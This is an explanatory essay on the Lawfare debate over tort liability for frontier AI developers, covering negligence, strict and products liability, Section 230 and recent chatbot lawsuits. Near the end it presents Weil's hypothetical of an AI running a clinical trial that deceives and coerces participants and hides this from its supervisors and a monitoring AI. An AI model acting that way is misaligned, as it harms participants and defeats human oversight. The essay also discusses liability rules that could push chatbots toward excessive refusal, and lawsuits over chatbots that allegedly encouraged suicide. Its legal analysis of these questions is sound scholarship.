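# The Lawfare Debate on Tort Liability for Frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

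## What is tort liability, and who argued about it in Lawfare?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets injured people sue the person or company that caused the injury. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a driver carelessly hitting a cyclist. In 2023 and 2024 Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, ran articles and podcasts on how tort law applies to companies that build artificial intelligence and whether that law should change. The Lawfare Institute publishes the site in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

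Liability became an open question after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Earlier internet companies had mostly hosted content from other people, and Section 230, a US statute of 1996, protects online services from liability for such content. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so it was unclear whether the statute covered them. As late as May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, saw "little if any regulation" of frontier AI development in the United States. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, at that time GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.) Two years later Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still called the regulation "anemic". Tort law was the default because it applies to a new technology without new legislation.

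### Courts, judges and juries

Each of the 50 US states has its own tort law, though these laws are closely related. Most tort law is common law, which judges make when deciding cases. A state legislature or Congress can change the rules by statute.

At trial, the judge settles questions of law and the jury settles questions of fact, as Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The judge decides what duty a company owed, and the jury decides whether the company breached it and how much money the plaintiff should get. A judge can overturn the jury's answer only if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

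An example from van der Merwe and colleagues helps show how the rules differ. A company's researchers are testing what its new AI model can do, and they prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment measures, spreads to millions of computers and causes significant property damage. Suppose it wrecks the presses of a print shop whose owner has never dealt with the AI company.

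### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It applies unless a special rule replaces it. Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a likelihood of more than 50 percent.

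Duty is seldom in dispute. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not come from a contract, so the print shop need not have been a customer. Courts make exceptions for whole classes of claims; some, for instance, say that a landowner owes no duty to trespassers. Choi thinks some courts might similarly find that the developer of a free AI service owes no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen when it was released.

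Breach would probably take up most of the trial. The shop has to show that a reasonably prudent developer would have contained the test better. The standard is objective, so inexperience is no excuse. If other developers run such tests on machines with no outside connection and this company did not, that counts strongly against it. But a company can follow its industry's custom and still lose if the whole industry is lax. The standard also doesn't require a developer to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. If the company had broken a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, many courts would treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

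The test for factual cause is whether the presses would still be running but for the company's carelessness. The shop must prove that the worm in its machines is the one that escaped from the lab, which may take extensive forensic work, and that proper containment would have held it. The company can argue that a worm this sophisticated would have got through any barrier available at the time.

Proximate cause excludes consequences that are too remote or unforeseeable. The shop's case is stronger here, since damage to computers is a foreseeable result of a worm. The shop need not show that the company could have predicted exactly how the harm would occur, as long as its general nature was foreseeable. Choi also finds little merit in the defense that the AI model was an independent actor whose behavior broke the causal chain. The shop's case would be weaker if a criminal, rather than the company's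 own staff, had asked for the worm. Courts may treat a third party's misuse as an intervening cause that ends the developer's liability, at least where the developer could not have foreseen it.

Injury means actual harm, normally to a body or to property. The print shop's wrecked presses qualify, and so do the earnings it lost while they stood idle. A publisher across town whose catalog came out late because the shop couldn't print it has suffered only what lawyers call pure economic loss, and most courts would reject its claim. Risk alone is not enough. If an engineer had shut the system down a second before the worm got out, the company would have been just as careless, but the print shop would have had no negligence claim against it.

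### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand.

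Under this rule the print shop would not have to prove breach. It would still have to prove that the escaped worm wrecked its presses, but good containment would be no defense. The main dispute would be whether the activity counts as abnormally dangerous, which the judge decides. Courts weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. The shop would point out that only a handful of companies build frontier models, and that a model able to write such a worm is a serious hazard. The company would reply that careful engineers could have fixed the flaw, so negligence is the proper rule.

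It is hard to say who would win. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that frontier AI development "could conceivably qualify" as an abnormally dangerous activity, but that courts are generally quite hesitant to add to the list of such activities. They also noted that courts typically decline to impose this kind of liability on a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its control. That would matter a great deal for a model already on sale, but it would not help the company in the worm case, because the worm escaped from the company's own test environment.

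### Defective products

Products liability is the body of tort law that holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused an injury. The plaintiff may be a buyer or a third party, according to the Service's *Products Liability* (2014), so the print shop could sue.

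On the facts so far, though, it would lose at once, because the company had not sold anything. The worm came out of an internal test. To see how the rule works, change the story a little. The company now sells the model, and a customer's security team asks it for a worm with which to test the customer's own defenses. The worm escapes from the customer's network and wrecks the same presses. The shop can now try to prove any of three kinds of defect:

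- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. The shop might show that the design included a filter against self-copying code, and that the copy this customer received lacked the filter because of a corrupted file. Such cases should be rare, since copies of a program are normally identical. The definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law whose framework, according to The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, did not anticipate how differently AI software fails from physical goods.
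- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and therefore in every copy. In many states the shop would have to point to a reasonable alternative, perhaps a model that refuses to write worms, which the company could have sold instead.
- A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. The shop might show that the company knew ordinary test networks could not hold the model's code and left this out of the documentation.

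Lawyers often call products liability strict because, in principle, the plaintiff need not prove that anyone was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues and Choi both qualify this description, since much of products liability law now depends on what was reasonable, to an extent that varies by state. Whether an AI model is a product is also unsettled. In May 2024, the most common view appeared to be that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical one. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the court in Garcia v. Character.AI has since ruled that a chatbot app could be a product.

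### Damages

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are money meant to make up for the harm. In theory, the award leaves the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. For the print shop, it would cover the presses and the lost earnings.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensatory ones, to punish or deter. Under current law, Weil told AXRP, a plaintiff must show malice or recklessness to get them, and the due process clause of the Constitution limits how large the punitive award can be relative to the compensatory one. A plaintiff might show malice or recklessness with a memo recording that an engineer had reported a hole in the test environment and a manager ordered the test to go ahead anyway, but not if everyone had overlooked the hole.

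### Liability as a price on risk

Damages compensate the victim and also make carelessness more expensive, which is the effect that interests economists. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction. The AI company and its customers agree on a price for the model without the print shop, and that price does not reflect the chance that a worm will wreck the shop's presses. Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the standard textbook response to a harmful externality is to make whoever generates the cost bear it.

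Suppose, for illustration, that a round of tests carries a 1 percent chance of an escape that would do $500 million of damage. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size, is $5 million. Isolating the test machines would cost $1 million and cut the chance to 0.1 percent, reducing the expected harm to $500,000. Society would benefit, because the $1 million prevents $4.5 million in expected harm, but a company that never pays for the damage would only lose $1 million. If the company is liable for the damage, the isolation is worth the money for it too.

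Negligence and strict liability both give the company a reason to isolate the machines. They differ on whether the company is liable for the $500,000 of expected harm that remains. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing if a worm escapes anyway. Under strict liability, it pays for those escapes too, so it also has a reason to ask whether the tests are worth running and to look for precautions that courts would not yet require.

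All this assumes that victims can trace the harm to a particular company and that the company can pay for it. Victims of pollution mostly cannot trace it, because many people each add a little to a shared harm, so a tax works better there. If the worm did more damage than the company is worth, the victims would bear the rest of the loss, and the threat of a lawsuit would no longer reflect the full risk. Much of the argument in Lawfare was about what to do in that case.

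### The contributions, by date

- February 22, 2023: Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, asked whether Section 230 covers text that a language model writes, and whether the law should shield such models. Perault, a contributing editor at Lawfare, later became head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- June 23, 2023: a podcast by Patja, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Negligence*, took up ordinary carelessness. What happens when a language model gives faulty medical advice or causes extreme emotional distress? Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and senior editor at Lawfare, discussed this with the law professors Jane Bambauer and Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu. People had already filed suits over false statements that language models had made about individuals.
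- January 2024: in a draft law review article, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, asked how tort law could deter harm too large for anyone to compensate. The draft did not appear in Lawfare, but the later exchange there grew out of it. Ramakrishnan lists it as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, under the new title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.
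- May 2024: Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, asked whether a state bill on frontier models went far enough.
- May 24, 2024: van der Merwe and colleagues asked what the tort system can do for responsible AI development before and after regulation arrives. Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit based in Oxford, and Ketan Ramakrishnan at Yale Law School.
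- The week ending August 9, 2024: Weil replied to them in Lawfare, on the question of whether tort law should be the main instrument of AI governance or a supplement to others. Berman (2024), in *The Week That Was*, included the reply in the site's digest for that Friday.
- September 2024: Lawfare published essays in a series of primers on AI liability, Lawfare's *AI on Trial*.

Rozenshtein edited the series with Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham. Lawfare produced it with the Georgetown Institute for Technology Law and Policy, with support from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. The editors wanted to compile the legal frameworks that might make the creators, deployers and users of AI liable for harm. On September 25, Sharkey (2024) asked in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* how the law of defective products can adapt to AI. The next day, Choi asked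 how negligence would work if courts looked at the people who build AI systems and not only at the systems. Other primers covered free speech, intellectual property and the powers of federal agencies. The project also included a conference, and Lawfare released a panel from it as a podcast on December 26, 2024. In that podcast, *Old Laws, New Tech* (Sharma, Sharkey and colleagues, 2024), Sharkey, Choi and Katrina Geddes discussed how traditional legal doctrines handle AI.

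## Could people harmed by AI already sue under existing law?

People harmed by AI can sue without waiting for a new statute. Suppose a woman photographs a wild mushroom and asks a chatbot whether she can eat it. The chatbot confidently says yes, but the mushroom is poisonous, and she needs a liver transplant. If she sues, the company will probably argue first that Section 230 bars the suit. If that fails, she has to show either that the people who built the chatbot were careless or that the chatbot was a defective product. The Lawfare writers disagreed about which of these two claims suits AI better.

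### Section 230 and the chatbot's answer

Judges allow a Section 230 defense only if the company meets all three parts of a test, which Perault applied to ChatGPT. First, the company must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which covers most things that people reach through a server. Second, the plaintiff must be trying to hold the company liable as the publisher or speaker of some content. Third, that content must come from another "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates it.

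The chatbot company would pass the first part and probably the second, since the woman is suing over what its chatbot told her, but it would have trouble with the third. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. A share in the authorship is therefore enough to lose the protection, even though the woman wrote the question and strangers wrote the web pages on which the company trained its model. Perault found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that drafts text has no such share. Twitter, by contrast, doesn't write its users' tweets. He thought the protection might survive where a model only ranks search results or highlights passages in them.

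He was uneasy about his own conclusion because he expected companies that faced suits under the laws of every state to restrict their chatbots to vetted users or withdraw them from some states. He expected startups to suffer most, because they can't pay for lawyers as Google and Microsoft can. Deleting "in part" from the statute would fix this, but it would also widen the protection of every other platform. Exempting language models by name would give their makers too little reason to prevent illegal content. So he suggested a separate law with a narrow immunity that would expire after two years. Companies would remain liable in some cases, such as when they were actively involved in federal crimes. Meanwhile, government-funded audit committees would study the models' effects and recommend permanent rules. He didn't expect Congress to pass any of these changes.

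Jess Miers of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* that Section 230 already covers chatbots. Miers acknowledged that Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, had suggested otherwise. But courts have protected Google for its search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which an algorithm assembles from other people's text. In a leading case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the court held that a website becomes a co-author only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost its protection for drop-down menus with allegedly discriminatory options but kept it for a blank box where users could add comments. Miers likened ChatGPT to the blank box because it produces nothing until a user types something.

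The comparison doesn't fit the mushroom case well. A snippet repeats words from a page that the user can open, but there may be no page that calls this mushroom safe. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, pointed out that a blogger who took each word of a defamatory post from a different website would still have written the post. Miers conceded to a reader in the comments that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and preferred to argue that the user creates the content by typing the prompt. That argument might work against someone who asks a chatbot to write a libel, but it is much less convincing against someone who asked a question and got a wrong answer.

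*Sorry Sydney*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, agreed with Perault about what the statute means but not about immunity. It argued that even if the web authors, the company and the user are all co-creators, the company is still partly responsible. To the concern that startups are less able to defend lawsuits than big companies, it replied that the same is true of small restaurants facing food-poisoning suits, and that this is no reason to make it easier for them to poison people. The group would reconsider if frivolous suits turned out to be holding back useful products. Its main objection was that a shield makes other people bear the losses from a barely tested technology, and under a two-year immunity those people could well include the woman with the new liver.

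The First Amendment is a separate defense. Volokh, a legal scholar at the Hoover Institution, thought it would probably protect most AI output, mainly because users have a right to receive information. The usual exceptions would still apply, so a company could be liable for defamation and, though he was less sure, for careless errors that lead to physical injury.

### Negligence: judging the builders

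Choi wanted courts to start with negligence because it examines people's conduct. He thought most AI policy focused too much on the technology. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bases some of its oversight on how much computing power was used to train a model, and such rules let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence suit, the woman's lawyers would ask how the team tested the chatbot on mushrooms, who saw the results and why the company released it anyway.

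The jury would then compare these people with reasonably prudent ones in the same position. A court would expect different levels of knowledge for different jobs. It might expect a person who builds models to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, and a person who cleans the data to know as much as a high school or college graduate. It is harder to say what the prudent person would have done. People have long tried to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development, but Choi saw only rival factions and little evidence that any one approach is safer. Guidance on AI was no firmer. The risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the thresholds to "human judgment". The agency acknowledges that experts haven't agreed on reliable ways to measure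 these qualities.

So the woman's expert might testify that any prudent developer would have made the chatbot refuse to identify wild mushrooms. The company's expert might testify that a general warning was normal, and the jury would have little basis for choosing between them. Choi saw some reason to hope for common standards, though, because few companies build commercial AI and they use similar methods. If useful standards emerged, breaking them could count as evidence of carelessness, and following them as evidence of care.

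Choi thought another standard, customary care, was arguably a better fit for now. Courts use it for doctors and lawyers, who often disagree about the best practice. A doctor is liable only for departing from an established custom of the profession, and where there are several schools of thought, following any one of them is enough, even a minority school. Under this standard, a developer who tested a model by one recognized method would not be liable just because the jury preferred another. Choi denied that this amounts to self-regulation, because experts would have to state the industry's customs in court, which would make its practices public. Some practices would also be so bad that a jury could condemn them without an expert. He suggested listing these, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

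A customary care standard would still leave a plaintiff little chance of winning by arguing that the whole industry is lax. For frontier AI, a handful of companies racing to release models would set the custom. If none of them tests its models on poisonous mushrooms, the woman loses unless she can persuade the court that the omission was obviously unacceptable.

Choi also considered stricter standards, including the "utmost care" that the law demands of innkeepers and common carriers, and a duty of loyalty to the people whose data a company holds. He found both too vague, because it was unclear what a developer would have to do differently. If courts treated developers as professionals, they would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not yet exist for AI work. If courts treated them as ordinary employees instead, their employers would share the liability and might try to avoid it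 by giving the work to outside contractors.

Choi saw SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models, as a step in the right direction. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. The protocols had to reflect a duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing, or materially enabling, a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, three days after Choi's essay appeared. Plaintiffs could still sue developers for negligence, since those claims never depended on the bill, but they would not have the written commitments it would have required, which a jury could have used to judge a company's conduct.

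### Products liability: judging the system

Sharkey thought that courts should judge the system rather than its builders' conduct, because outsiders can see so little of that conduct. Under this approach, the woman would not have to reconstruct how the builders tested the chatbot. She could argue that a chatbot that declines to identify wild mushrooms would have been a safer and feasible design.

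Sharkey also valued lawsuits for the information they produce, and took drug regulation as her model. The Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale, but some dangers appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of suits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for these dangers, and the agency can tighten its requirements in response. No agency did such a review of AI systems before their release. Products liability could therefore put some pressure on companies in the meantime and show regulators what to require later.

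All of this assumes that an AI system is a product. Courts have usually separated products from services and tangible things from intangible ones. In the precedent nearest to the woman's case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people who had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to pick became severely ill and sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed their products liability claims. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges thought the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use a chart, which is "pure thought and expression". Courts have since rejected similar claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

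Sharkey thought that courts should mainly consider whether a thing is mass-produced and exposes many people to the same risk. They should stop deciding cases on resemblances, such as whether a chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph is more like the chart or the book. A federal court in Hawaii had refused to treat scuba lessons as a product partly because the seller marketed them to a small group. The Second Circuit had treated navigation charts as products because every buyer got the same chart. ChatGPT is a product by this test because the underlying code is the same for everyone. An AI agent that a developer has fine-tuned on one law firm's files to imitate that firm's work looks more like a service.

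But *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* was mass-produced too, and a court that adopted the test would have to explain why its publisher escaped liability. The Ninth Circuit's reasons had nothing to do with the number of copies, and according to Volokh they were partly about the First Amendment. Courts also disagree about what counts as the same product. A California state court held that products liability does not suit social media platforms, because the same algorithm gives each user a different experience. A federal court in California examined the platforms feature by feature and treated the allegedly defective features as products.

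Sharkey proposed getting around the definition by identifying the party that could most cheaply have prevented the harm. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The Florida court held that the app was a product, in large part because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

Sharkey applied the same reasoning to changes that other people make after a product's release. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a "bare metal" turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that another company added later. Similarly, she suggested, the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learned that users were fine-tuning the system on images of child sexual abuse. However, *DeVries* was a maritime-law ruling about Navy sailors, and the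 Court expressly declined to set a rule for other settings. The duty also applied only where the equipment required the added part. An image generator works without abusive training data, which weakens her analogy.

Choi feared that treating AI as a product would embolden companies to disclaim responsibility for what users did with a model after its release. A court that calls a product defective places the fault in the product rather than in the people who made it. That fiction is useful for a toaster, which is finished when it leaves the factory, but Choi thought it was a poor fit for AI. Sharkey had pointed out that manufacturers also have duties after the sale, including a duty to warn of dangers they learn about later. Her answer works best for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which the company can correct quickly. Choi's worry is more serious for models that anyone can download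 and alter.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduced, Sharkey and Ken Abraham argue that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, would usually be unworkable. They would let the liability rule vary with the application and the type of harm.

### What courts have done since

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in a suit that Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, and he had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the company was to blame.

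The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was a service rather than a product. Garcia objected to things the characters had told her son, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because it did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and because the characters imitated human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. It cited *Brookes v. Lyft* for this distinction, not for Sharkey's point about who could best control the risk. The distinction is similar to the one in *Winter*, and under it the woman with the mushroom should base her claim on the missing safeguard rather than on the sentence that misled her.

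The court agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive information. But it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The ruling doesn't establish that AI output is unprotected. The judge also let the negligence claim proceed, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it.

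Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury. The court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

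Two 2026 social media cases bear on the choice between negligence and products liability. In March, a California jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had been unwilling to extend products liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, so the plaintiffs won on negligence, the route Choi favors. In April, Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 did not bar a similar suit by the state's attorney general, as Crowell & Moring explained in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

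Courts have also begun to apply Section 230 to generative AI, and so far the results fit Perault's distinction between writing text and selecting it. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped fraudsters write advertisements for a stock scam. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to give the tools Section 230 protection. The same day, the judge dismissed a companion suit over algorithms that merely amplified such advertisements. The plaintiffs still lost in the end, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. An earlier ruling from the same district, described in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, kept the protection for a platform that used generative AI to moderate posts. These are trial-court decisions, which don't bind other courts.

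OpenAI has won at least one case on ordinary tort principles, a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT that a Georgia court rejected in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, given OpenAI's disclaimers, and that the company's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. Volokh had argued that such disclaimers do not defeat a libel claim, just as a newspaper cannot escape a libel suit by warning that its stories may be wrong.

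Members of Congress have proposed settling both questions by statute. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed denying Section 230 protection to generative AI altogether. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* criticized their proposal as too blunt. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products.

Meanwhile the suits have multiplied. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits (analyzed in Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco in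 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

In some of these cases the victim was not the person using the chatbot. In one state suit, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit over Soelberg's own death go ahead alongside it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

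## How would Weil make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk?

The families suing OpenAI and Character.AI want compensation that a large company can afford. Gabriel Weil also wants tort law to deter disasters that no company could pay for, and he thinks current law fails to do this for two reasons.

Negligence is hard to prove because the plaintiff has to name a precaution that the company should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so there may be no such precaution. Weil doubts that courts would count keeping the model off the market as one. Weil points out that if an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk.

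The other reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. Weil told AXRP that the largest liability insurance policies cover around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh regulations, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills ten thousand people or ten million, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil calls harm that the liable party could pay for "practically compensable" and the risk of greater harm "uninsurable". His paper put the line between them at $1 trillion, but he would start lower and raise it for any company that showed it could buy more coverage.

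Weil proposes strict liability for the first problem, a new use of punitive damages for the second, and compulsory insurance. He was still presenting this plan in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by him.

### The case for strict liability

The case for strict liability is that frontier AI, like blasting, is an abnormally dangerous activity. In an online comment replying to a critic, Weil argued that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. He also thought the evidence showed that training remains highly risky even with reasonable care, though he expected this point to be controversial. He acknowledged that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

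In 2026, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the Lawfare article that Weil replied to, gave reasons to doubt that courts would go this far. One is that courts are reluctant to apply this rule to sellers. In gun cases, for example, they reason that the danger lies in the misuse of guns, not their sale. Another is that frontier training may not stay uncommon for long. Weil had called it uncommon "at least with current technology", and Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to have models with dangerous capabilities soon.

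A legislature could override both objections, but it would have to decide which capabilities count as abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code does, or one that finds them only in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that these models differ mainly in how much risk they create, which courts already weigh when deciding negligence.

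His main objection is that a developer that must pay for all the harm from its chatbot's answers, but receives only part of the benefit, will make the chatbot refuse too often. Suppose someone asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people who ask will benefit from the answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the information had been unreasonable.

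Weil had anticipated this argument in Lawfare. He wrote that if AI development benefits the public, the government should subsidize it with grants, tax credits or prizes, because letting companies leave the cost of accidents with the victims is a poorly targeted subsidy. He added that developers may be able to make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, in which case liability mostly pushes them to do so. Ramakrishnan answers that a grant would not change how the chatbot responds to the next question about doses, because the company keeps the grant whether or not the chatbot answers, but pays for harm only if it does. A subsidy for particular answers could fix this, but he thinks it would be hard to run and legislators are unlikely to enact it.

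Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday harms. However, Weil's rule covers only harms that arise from the inherently dangerous nature of the activity, and a painkiller overdose is hard to describe that way. The objection is also weaker for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because society loses much less if that model refuses too often. Cybersecurity is a harder case because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks even if the model also helped people make repairs, and it would give the developer no credit for that benefit.

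Choi objected that if developers don't know how to prevent a harm, strict liability only penalizes them. Weil's answer is that they can wait. He told AXRP that if a company thought a deployment carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to hold off for, say, six months until researchers had better tools for understanding the model. This works if the company suspects the danger in advance, but does little about dangers nobody foresees.

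### Could negligence do the same job?

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence covers more than Weil says, because courts can find that a company was careless to release a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts don't treat the decision to drive as careless because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it has not accepted the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously in ways their makers can't predict. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that argued it could not have reduced the danger would "invite a punitive damages award". He found no developer that had tried this defense in court. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

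Weil would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

These arguments answer much of Weil's complaint about proof, but the *Lance* ruling concerned a drug that nobody should take. A frontier model, by contrast, may be useful to millions of people and carry a tiny risk of disaster, and a jury could reasonably decide that the company was right to release it. In that case, only strict liability would give the company a reason to reduce that risk further.

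Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is nevertheless the better rule when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Under strict liability, a catastrophe bankrupts the company however careful it was. Under negligence, care may save it. He imagines a company worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and must choose one of three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Remaining risk of catastrophe |
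|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent |

He concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive program. He doesn't work out the costs, which support his conclusion only for the advanced program. With the basic program, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing its $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, or $60 million including the program's own cost. The advanced program is cheaper, at $50 million, if a court would then excuse the company. The comprehensive program costs $200 million, so the company would reject it even if it guaranteed immunity. Yet society would want the company to buy it, because it cuts the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. Strict liability does no better here, since the company would choose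 the basic program. Weil's punitive damages are meant for this kind of case.

### The clinical trial

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

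Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion. Nobody could collect this money after the catastrophe, so Weil would make the developer pay it now as punitive damages. Each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

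Weil considers the trial a near miss because the people who deployed the system were lucky in how it failed. Another system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more harm, and they could not have been confident beforehand that theirs would not do the same. The participants would receive a windfall, since each would get 200 times the value of the injury. Weil suggests a law that would divert part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

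In a follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

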